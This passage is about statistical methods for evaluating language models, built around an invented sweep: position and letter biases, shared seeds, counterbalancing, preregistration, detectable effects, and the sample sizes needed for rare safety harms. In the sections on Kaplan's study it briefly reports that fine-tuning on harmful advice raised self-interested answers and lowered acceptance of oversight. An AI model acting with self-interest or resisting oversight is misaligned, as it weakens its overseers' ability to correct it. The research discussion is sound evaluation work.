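Suppose $\alpha$ is 1. If the two options are equally good, $g$ is zero and the model chooses whichever comes first 73% of the time. If one option is better by 3, the model chooses it 98% of the time when it comes first and 88% when it comes second. Now suppose the model always gives its highest-scoring answer. Position then decides the choice whenever the options differ by less than 1, and otherwise has no effect. A model that is indifferent between two options will choose the first one every time, which looks like a firm preference unless the options are also tested in the opposite order.

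Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option could change how strongly a model favoured it. The models' rankings of the investments stayed fairly stable, however, and the instability changed their choices only when the options were close in value.

This limits what the analyst can learn by subtracting the arbitrary baseline. Position has its greatest influence on arbitrary items because the models have no preference between the options. If the models strongly prefer the cautious plan, position may contribute nothing to their agreement on it, and subtracting 45% would remove real agreement. A high baseline therefore leaves the claimed preference unproven but still possible.

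Swapping the options on the real item is a more direct test for position preference. If the same seven models choose the cautious plan in both orders, a preference for one position cannot explain their agreement. If they all switch plans, they share a position preference. Swapping does not rule out other shared habits, such as favouring the plan with the longer description. To test for those, the analyst still needs arbitrary items that contain the same feature.

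### A letter preference that looked like missing knowledge

Shared habits can also affect items that do have right answers. Ali tested 24 models from ten families on 500 four-option MMLU questions, looking for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. Such a group could form because its questions all require the same piece of knowledge, which some of the models lack.

The analysis uses a table of whether each answer was right. It calculates the correlation between each pair of questions across the 24 models, then finds the main patterns in those correlations. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, which measures its size, and a loading for each question, which measures how strongly the question belongs to the pattern. The largest pattern was overall skill, because strong models get most questions right and weak models get few right.

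The second pattern had an eigenvalue of 49.9. Ali compared this with three kinds of simulation in which the models differed in overall skill and could guess. In each, fewer than 1% of the simulated datasets had a second eigenvalue that large. An analyst could easily have concluded from this that some of the models had the same gaps in their knowledge.

Every model answered each question four times, with the options shifted by zero, one, two or three places, to test whether the pattern reflects missing knowledge or a preference for certain letters. If a question's correct answer moves from B to C, its loading should stay the same under the knowledge explanation, but under the letter explanation it should become like the loadings of questions whose answer was originally at C. The loadings followed the letter (correlations of 0.60 to 0.64) and hardly followed the question (−0.06 to 0.16).

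One small model, Llama-3.2-1B, caused much of this. It answered "A" 81% of the time, so it did well on questions whose answer was A and worse than chance on the rest. Two other small models answered "D" more than half the time. Questions with the same correct letter therefore tended to be right or wrong together, even though the table of results didn't include the letters.

Removing Llama-3.2-1B lowered the second eigenvalue from 49.9 to 35.0, which is within the range that skill and guessing could produce. Removing any other single model left it between 47.1 and 52.4. A smaller unexplained pattern remained without Llama-3.2-1B, so that model was not the only cause.

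Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four positions. A model that guesses with a fixed letter preference has at most a 1 in 256 chance of doing this, because the probabilities of its four letters add up to one, so their product cannot exceed $(1/4)^4$. Under this scoring, the second eigenvalue was no longer unusual. The next two were slightly too large, with p-values of 0.026 and 0.041 under two different assumptions about skill. The test gave somewhat too many false positives in simulations, and correcting for that put the p-values between 0.017 and 0.057.

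Even this small remainder depended on near-duplicate models. Before running the test, Ali had listed groups of models that were successive releases or variants of one another. Keeping only one model from each group made the result non-significant in all 24 possible selections, while removing five other models at random left it significant in all 24 attempts. In a later analysis, the effect came mainly from two pairs, Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. Removing Llama-3.2-1B alone also made the result non-significant, as did dropping the 217 questions with at least one unreadable reply.

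The study does not rule out shared knowledge gaps among models. In simulations, the stricter test usually detected a second skill that affected 125 science and mathematics questions as much as overall skill did, but it detected one half as strong only about a fifth of the time. Ali also chose several of the analyses after seeing the data and did not test why the models within each pair fail together, so those models may lack the same knowledge. The rotation does establish that the largest pattern beyond skill came from the format of the questions.

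The same approach would help with the arbitrary items in the invented sweep. The analyst could swap the positions of the two code names and check whether the majority still chooses the same position or the same name. This would show which shared habit is behind the agreement.

### Shared random seeds

Software for running models can also make answers agree. When a model samples an answer, the software uses random numbers to choose each token, and a seed determines those numbers. An analyst who sets one seed for a whole run, perhaps to make it repeatable, gives every question the same random numbers. If those numbers favour "B" when the model names its answer, they favour "B" on every question.

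Ali tested this by asking one model the same questions many times. In 12 experiments with a separate seed for every answer, Ali detected no tendency for groups of questions to be answered right or wrong together. When all the questions in a run of Qwen2.5-7B shared a seed, this tendency was strong. The largest eigenvalue was 10.0, against a limit of 2.7 for independent answers, and the questions were grouped mostly by which letter was correct.

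The share of answers going to each letter had about 12 times the variance between runs that independent answers would produce, a sign that individual runs favoured particular letters. The number of correct answers in each run did not reveal this, because a run that favoured B gained on questions where B was correct and lost on the others.

This would matter in the invented sweep if the answer that counts as the behaviour were always in the same position. The gains and losses would no longer cancel, and one unlucky seed could shift a model's whole rate. With a variance 12 times larger than the usual formula assumes, the standard error from that formula would be about 3.4 times too small. Giving each answer its own seed avoids the problem.

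Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. In another of Ali's experiments, each run used a new set of five worked examples and put the same set before every question. Llama-3-8B tended to copy the examples' answer letters, which again made accuracy on questions with the same correct letter rise and fall together across runs. The analyst should therefore vary the examples within a run, and use the same examples before real and arbitrary items.

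### Choosing the right chance rate

The calculation that gave 1.4 items out of 20 assumes that each model is equally likely to choose either option. Without that assumption, independent models can agree much more often. The table shows the effect when all models choose independently and have the same probability of choosing the first option.

| Probability of choosing the first option | Two models agree | At least seven of eight agree |
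|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 7% |
| 70% | 58% | 26% |
| 80% | 68% | 50% |
| 93% | 87% | 90% |

The nine out of 20 in the invented sweep would be typical if each model chose the first option 78% of the time, so we don't need a more complicated connection between the models to explain it.

The same arithmetic applies to one model answering an item twice. If a model chooses the first of two options 93% of the time regardless of the item, its two answers match with probability $0.93^2+0.07^2$, or 87%. An analyst who compared this with a 50% baseline would think the model was responding consistently to the content. A better baseline uses how often each model chooses each option, as the study of GPT-4.1 and three Claude models in the previous section did for wrong answers.

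Agreement above even this baseline doesn't show what the models are responding to. Huynh (2026), in *Consistency Without Alignment*, tested seven models on a task adapted from a board game. The model is given a hidden pair of objects and has to hint at them by choosing one option from a fixed menu, such as a list of sizes. The menu is small enough to calculate exactly how well a random chooser would do.

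Huynh scored each of the seven models in three ways, giving 21 results. In all 21, the model's choices depended on the item and not just on its usual preferences among the options. Yet in eight, the measure the task was designed around could not distinguish the model from a random chooser, and in five the model described the objects worse than a random chooser would. The models responded to something in the items, but often not to what mattered for the task. In the invented sweep, excess agreement on the real items would likewise not show whether the models were responding to caution or to some other difference between the plans.

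### What counterbalancing can hide

Many researchers control for position preferences by counterbalancing, which means showing each option first in half of the trials and averaging the results. This removes the average effect of position, but it can make a model that ignores the content look neutral. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) studied this problem in nine models, using 18 dilemmas about values. Each model answered every dilemma 40 times, 20 in each order.

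On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times. Since each option was listed as B in half of the trials, the model appeared to choose each option exactly 50% of the time, as a model with evenly balanced views would. Won and colleagues call this a position lock. A position lock can also make models look alike, because any two models that always answer "B" will both score 50% on every dilemma.

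The lock is easy to detect before averaging. For each dilemma, Won and colleagues checked whether the model's majority answer was the same letter in both orders. A model with no preference would appear locked by chance on about six of the 18 dilemmas (34%). Each order has an 18% chance of an exact 10–10 tie, which doesn't count as a lock, so the chance that neither is tied is 68%. The majority letters match in half of those cases.

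| Model | Same letter in both orders, standard setting | Same letter in both orders, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 18 | 3 of 18 |

DeepSeek's result in the standard setting is clear. Opus's has a p-value of 0.017, which a Bonferroni correction for nine models would raise to 0.15, and Sonnet's is consistent with chance. All three counts fell when the researchers used a different connection to the models and allowed them to reason before answering.

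Opus's choices became much more decisive when the researchers switched from a command-line program to a direct connection with reasoning still off, so reasoning does not explain all of the change. On a scale from 0 (every dilemma split evenly) to 1 (the same option every time), its score rose from 0.34 to 0.66, and it stayed about the same with reasoning on. Won and colleagues conclude that a score near zero has no clear meaning until the analyst has ruled out a position lock. They do not claim that the later scores are the models' true values.

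Counterbalancing is still worth doing because a position preference pulls a counterbalanced result towards 50%, so it can't by itself put several models on the same side of a choice. If seven of the eight models in the invented sweep chose the cautious plan in 90% of counterbalanced trials, the analyst could rule out position as the cause. If all eight scored close to 50%, the analyst would have to check each order separately before reporting that the models were neutral.

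### Items that only look arbitrary

Some supposedly arbitrary items carry meaning. The number 42 is a famous joke answer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, so models that choose it may all be drawing on the same cultural reference. Coronado-Blázquez read the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 produced before giving a number. In about 60% of cases, the reasoning described elaborate methods, such as simulated dice, but the model eventually just chose a number, often mentioning 42 or 73 as well-known choices.

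People have similar favourites. Kubovy and Psotka, psychologists cited by Ansari, combined their own survey with three earlier ones. Of the 1,770 people asked for a number from 0 to 9, 28% chose 7, compared with the 10% expected from an even spread. Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people want their answer to look spontaneous, so they rule out the ends of the range, the middle, even numbers and multiples of 3.

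The tuned models in Ansari's study match only part of that explanation of people's choices. They avoid the ends of the range and, between 1 and 100, mostly prefer odd numbers, but they hardly avoid the middle. They also avoid round numbers, which the explanation does not include. Human habits in the training data may therefore explain some of the models' agreement, but Ansari did not test this.

If arbitrary items carry real content, agreement on them will set the baseline too high and make genuine shared preferences harder to detect. In the invented sweep, one code name might sound safer than the other, and the models would then agree for a reason related to caution. The analyst can test the items on people first and drop any for which people clearly favor one option. That will not catch associations that only models have, so it is safer to use several kinds of arbitrary item and check whether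 their baselines are similar. As with other known negatives, the analyst should choose the items before seeing how the models answer.

### Testing claims of shared preferences

Buchanan and Foster report that all 12 of their models were averse to risk, which is exactly the kind of claim that arbitrary agreement could undermine. Their design deals with the most obvious objection. They assume that the value of an investment to a model is

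$$V = \mu-\beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $\beta$ the aversion to risk. One of their examples offers a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, or a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. By this formula, a model would choose the safer investment if $\beta$ were above about 1.7.

They estimated $\beta$ from how choices changed across many such pairs. A preference for the first option adds roughly the same amount to every comparison, whatever the returns and risks, so it changes how often a model answers "A" but not how its answers respond to risk. They also included strictly arbitrary items, in which both letters stood for the same investment. Models often did poorly on these, but when one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk, they almost always chose it. A shared position preference is therefore a poor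 explanation for the risk aversion.

Other explanations remain possible. The models answered with one letter and no reasoning, and adding a clearly worse third investment could change how strongly they preferred one of the original two. A further control could replace "expected return" and "standard deviation" with invented terms that have no financial meaning. If the models still favoured a high first number and a low second one, part of the apparent risk aversion would come from the way the numbers were presented. Because models' errors are correlated, 12 models with the same preference provide less evidence than 12 independent findings would.

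Forced choices can also exaggerate a weak preference. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer "A" 70% of the time and "B" 30% of the time, it answered "A" in all 200 calls. It gave the correct proportions when asked to describe them instead. If models treat their own slight preferences the same way, eight models that each lean 55% towards the cautious plan could all choose it.

Repeating a question may not show how strong a model's preference is. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of people and asked it to answer opinion-survey questions as those people would. In 57% of the combinations of person and question, it gave the same answer all 50 times. Such consistency is normal for a tuned model, so it is weak evidence of a strong preference. To measure strength, the analyst can make the cautious plan gradually worse, for example by raising its cost, and record the point at which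 each model switches.

Claims that models disagree are less vulnerable to position effects. A model with a position lock scores 50% in a counterbalanced test, so locks can't put two models on opposite sides of a dilemma. Won and colleagues set aside the unreliable scores near zero and still found dilemmas on which models from different companies chose opposite options. Some of those disagreements remained after they excluded results close to 50%, so at least some of the models' choices depended on the content of the dilemmas.

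## What should be done with a result that survives?

A result that passes the corrections and controls is a good candidate for a new test, but the only evidence for it is still the data that suggested it. The invented 6-point difference is a weaker candidate, because it was no longer significant at the 1% level after either a Bonferroni correction or calibration against the controls. It may still be worth retesting, because the sweep was too small to rule out a real difference. The follow-up is the same in either case:

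1. Write down the hypothesis and the analysis, including the direction of the effect, the judge's instructions, the rules for dropping items, the significance level and the number of items.
2. Write new items without seeing how either model answers them.
3. Run both models on the new items in the same session, with new known-negative controls and a positive control.
4. Publish the outcome whichever way it goes, along with every comparison from the original sweep.

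The plan includes only one comparison, so the retest needs no correction for the other 39. The analyst has to run the baseline on the new items too, because its original 24% may have been low by chance. The analyst should analyze the new items separately from the old ones, since pooling them would bring back the error that made the result stand out.

### Kaplan's two candidates

Kaplan followed this order in his study of drift. In a preliminary run, he compared Qwen3.5-9B fine-tuned on harmful medical advice with the same model fine-tuned on correct advice, using 47 question stems covering seven kinds of behaviour. The overall rate of aligned answers fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise. But the rate fell by about 18 points for self-interest and by about 16 points for acceptance of oversight, though the latter drop was borderline.

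He then wrote 30 new stems for each of these two behaviours and based all his main results on them. He also fixed each experiment's main comparison before running it. On the new questions, the self-interest drop was 12 points, with an interval from 8 to 17. The preliminary interval ran from about 7 to 30 points, so the two results are compatible. Some shrinkage is normal for an effect chosen because it looked large.

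The oversight result did not clearly hold when retested. Acceptance of oversight dropped by about 3 points, less than the roughly 6 points the test could reliably detect. That is good evidence against a 16-point drop, but a small one remains possible. When Kaplan switched off the model's reasoning, acceptance dropped by 17 points, so the failed retest applies only to the setting with reasoning on.

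### Confirming an analysis on the next model

New items offer less protection if the analyst can keep adjusting the analysis after seeing the answers. Researchers often guard against this by preregistration, which means filing a dated plan before collecting data. With an existing language model, however, a researcher can privately try prompts until one gives the desired result and only then file the plan. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a protocol that prevents this:

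1. Settle the analysis on current models.
2. Preregister it, with precise rules for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the analysis on that model without changes.

They tested the protocol on two data-labeling tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews was written by AI. The reviews date from 2020, so presumably none were. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day actually had fewer in about half the pairs.

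Thomas and colleagues ran 20 models with 11 configurations of prompt, output format and sampling settings. They counted a configuration as a "hack" if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. They then checked whether each hack also worked on the next model released. The last column of the table, calculated from their published results, shows how often any configuration crossed the threshold.

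| Task | Hacks | Failed on the next model | Worked on the next model | All usable results over the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) | 6 (26%) | 12% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) | 12 (27%) | 24% |

In the diary task, a configuration that had just crossed the threshold was hardly more likely than any other to cross it on the next model. Many of these hacks were probably due to chance, since 100 pairs with a true rate of 50% would give 53% or more about 31% of the time. The protocol stopped them mostly by filtering out noise. The peer-review figures suggest that some hacks do carry over between models.

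Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment. Seven configurations had worked as hacks on the last model released before the plan, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model after it. When the researchers resampled the diaries to create real effects, the next model detected those effects about as often as a second run of the same model did. The median wait for a new model would have been about ten days. Using a newer model without committing to an analysis would not have been enough, because four of the six models released after the plan still had at least one configuration that worked as a hack.

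In the invented sweep, testing the next model can't confirm a claim about one particular model, because the two may really behave differently. The protocol is better suited to the judge, since the analyst could commit to scoring the new answers with the first eligible judge released after the plan.

### How small an effect can the retest detect?

A retest can fail simply because it is too small. The minimum detectable effect is the true difference that a test would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. At the 5% level, a measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. Random error puts it no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true difference 80% of the time, so

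$$\text{minimum detectable effect} = (1.96+0.84)\times\mathrm{SE} = 2.8\times\mathrm{SE}$$

In the invented sweep this is 5.6 points. Smaller effects can still be detected, since a true difference of 3.9 points would be found half the time. The figure does not rule out larger effects either, as *MOSAIC* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory in conversational systems, points out.

Kaplan reports the minimum detectable drift for many of his comparisons. The table gives three, in percentage points.

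| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful training data against none | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% harmful training data against none | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama: fine-tuned on correct advice against unmodified | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions. Its answers varied little, so the test could detect a small change. The harmful-request set had only 35 questions, so it could detect only large changes.

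The minimum detectable effect also depends on how often the models disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives the standard error of a paired difference as about $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the share of items that only one model gets right. If the two invented models disagreed on 5% of the items instead of 20%, the minimum detectable effect would fall from 5.6 points to 2.8.

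Sampling several answers to each question can also help. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example from Miller in which this lowered the smallest detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. It does not remove the error from the choice of questions.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tests models as stand-ins for survey respondents. Correcting for all 666 pairs of 37 models raised the smallest detectable effect from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.28 with that correction would take about three times as much data, an increase that retesting a single comparison avoids.

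A strict procedure such as JANUS can miss real differences. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same size as their own, each with one real pattern. JANUS confirmed a 10-point difference in only 1.5% to 3.7% of runs. It reached a confirmation rate of about 80% only when the difference was 36–37 points in two of the audits and 46–47 points in the third. More data would reduce the misses but not eliminate them, because a true difference of 8 points would fail JANUS's 10-point holdout check however large the holdout was.

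### Choosing a positive control

The table-lookup test in the same study was a positive control, because Repantis and colleagues had added the extra lookups to make some questions harder. But the error rates differed by 57.5 points, so JANUS's success there is weak evidence that it can find a 10-point difference.

The known difference in a positive control should be about as large as the effect the analyst is looking for. In the invented sweep, the analyst could take a second sample of the baseline's answers and replace clean answers on 3% of the items with answers that people have confirmed show the behaviour. This creates a known difference of 3 points. If the procedure usually misses it, a non-significant retest would be weak evidence against a real effect of that size.

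When the control is a trained model, the analyst should also check that the training worked. Kaplan did this by asking his fine-tuned models medical questions not in their training data. With reasoning off, the Qwen model trained only on harmful advice gave harmful answers to 54% of them. If answers to the self-interest questions had not changed, he could have ruled out ineffective training as the explanation.

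### What can a non-significant retest show?

*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how stored memories change when different language models handle them, found a non-significant difference of 0.009. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.033 or larger, and would have needed 10 to 15 times as much data to detect one of 0.009. The result is therefore as compatible with a small effect as with none.

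An equivalence bound shows how large an effect could remain. It is the smallest range centred on zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the analyst tests the upper and lower limits separately, each at the 5% level. Suppose one of the 39 non-significant differences in the invented sweep is 1 point, with a standard error of 2. Its interval runs from −2.3 to 4.3, so the bound is ±4.3 points. With 3.5 times as many items and the same difference, the bound would be ±2.8.

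The analyst should decide in advance what size of effect matters, because that determines whether a bound is small enough. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) uses a limit of ±3 points to judge whether emotional stories affect models' decisions. Across 14,618 decisions, the average effect was 0.3 points, well within that limit. A single condition with 20 answers could reliably detect only effects of about 44 points or more.

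An equivalence bound also applies only to the settings tested. With reasoning on, Qwen fine-tuned on 75% harmful advice stayed within ±3 points of the version trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, its rate of aligned answers to the self-interest questions was 30 points lower than that version's. Kaplan used ±5 points as a reference for "no effect" but acknowledges that he had not set it before measuring.

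### Rare but severe behaviours

With the usual 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, there is a 20% chance of missing a real effect, which may be too high if the behaviour is dangerous. By Kaplan's figures, raising power to 95% with the same number of items increases the minimum detectable effect by a factor of 1.29. To keep the detectable effect the same, the analyst would need about 1.66 times as many items.

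Rare behaviours need far larger tests. Distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% with 80% power takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines eight sets of safety tests and finds them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the upper 95% confidence limit on the harm rate is 0.57%. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would pass such a test 59% of the time.

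Kaur sets the required evidence by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model costs $L$ times as much as an unnecessary delay. Delaying then has the lower expected cost if

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe}) > \frac{1}{1+L}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. With $L=100$, it is about 1%. To meet the 1% threshold when the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, a clean result must be at least 100 times less likely for an unsafe model than for an acceptable one. Kaur calculates that, when the acceptable harm rate is half the unsafe one, this takes 914 prompts for an unsafe rate of 1% and about 92,000 for a rate of 0.01%.

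A test that better separates unsafe models from acceptable ones can reduce these numbers. Suppose expert testers can draw out the harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt would then be as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. These rates are illustrative, and measuring the 90% would require a positive control, such as a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says that developers often build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

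### Should anyone act on an unconfirmed warning?

If missing a danger is far worse than a false alarm, even a doubtful warning can justify action. Under the most pessimistic assumptions considered earlier, the hypothetical result had a 5% chance of being real. With $L=100$, that would be enough to justify delaying a release. Waiting for confirmation could also cause harm if the model is already in use.

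The main argument against acting on a surviving result is that 87% of sweeps like the invented one would produce a warning even if every model were harmless, given the false-positive rate measured with the controls. A developer who delayed a release after every warning would rarely release anything, and people would probably start ignoring the warnings. The value of $L$ is also hard to estimate, and a high enough value would justify acting on almost any result.

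The right response depends on how much delay the action causes and how easily it can be undone. If a retest takes a few days, holding back a release that long is reasonable even when the warning is probably false. A public accusation is much harder to undo and should wait for confirmation. An invented 6-point rise in some ordinary behaviour would not justify an $L$ of 100.

For severe behaviours, people should read the flagged answers immediately. One genuine example that others can reproduce is strong evidence that the model can show the behaviour, whether or not its rate is significantly higher than the baseline's.

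### Finishing the invented sweep

Suppose the true difference in the invented sweep is 3 points. For 80% power, the standard error must be $3/2.8$, or 1.07 points. The original 500 items gave a standard error of 2 points, so the retest needs $500\times(2/1.07)^2$, or about 1,750 items, which is 3.5 times as many.

This calculation leaves out the systematic error, which had a standard deviation of 1.5 points among the controls and doesn't shrink with more items.

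| Items | Random standard error (points) | Detectable effect, random error only (points) | Detectable effect, both errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| 1,750 | 1.07 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| 8,000 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 4.2 |

Even with unlimited items, a calibrated test would detect the 3-point difference only about half the time, so the analyst has to find and remove the artefact. Suppose the judge flags too many of the newer model's answers that people have confirmed are clean. The analyst rewrites the judge's instructions, tests them on the old answers, and finalizes the wording before running any new items. If this cuts the standard deviation of the systematic error to 0.5 points, about 2,200 items will give 80% power.

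The analyst runs the retest at that size with 60 new known negatives. Their errors average about zero and are consistent with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The newer model's rate of the behaviour is 3.2 points higher than the baseline's, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 and a p-value of 0.003.

That is almost the same p-value as in the original sweep, but it is much stronger evidence because the analyst chose this comparison in advance and the calculation includes systematic error. However, 60 controls can't measure a small systematic error precisely. If its standard deviation were 0.9 points, near the top of the plausible range, the p-value would be 0.014. The difference is probably real, but about half as large as it first appeared.

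### What to report

Readers can judge a result like this only if they know how the analyst found it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives much of this information for an automated search for biases in language models. It reports how many concepts were tested, typically 30 to 190 per model, describes its Bonferroni correction and analyses the minimum detectable effect. It also reports that the 95% intervals exclude zero for only 35 of the 52 biases detected. The other 17 intervals may include zero because of a difference in method, since the intervals appear to treat paired answers as unrelated, but readers can still see which findings are less certain.

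Such detail is uncommon in safety reports. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful responses and the exact number of trials. A report on the invented sweep should include:

- The number of comparisons: 40 in the original sweep and one in the retest, with the results of all 41.
- The controls and their results: three of the first 60 known negatives were significant at the 1% level, followed by the results of the 60 new ones and of the positive control.
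- The detectable effect: 7.0 points in the original sweep and 3.0 in the retest, both with systematic error included.
- The selection steps: why the analyst retested this comparison, how the judge's instructions changed, and which prompts, metrics or items the analyst tried and dropped.
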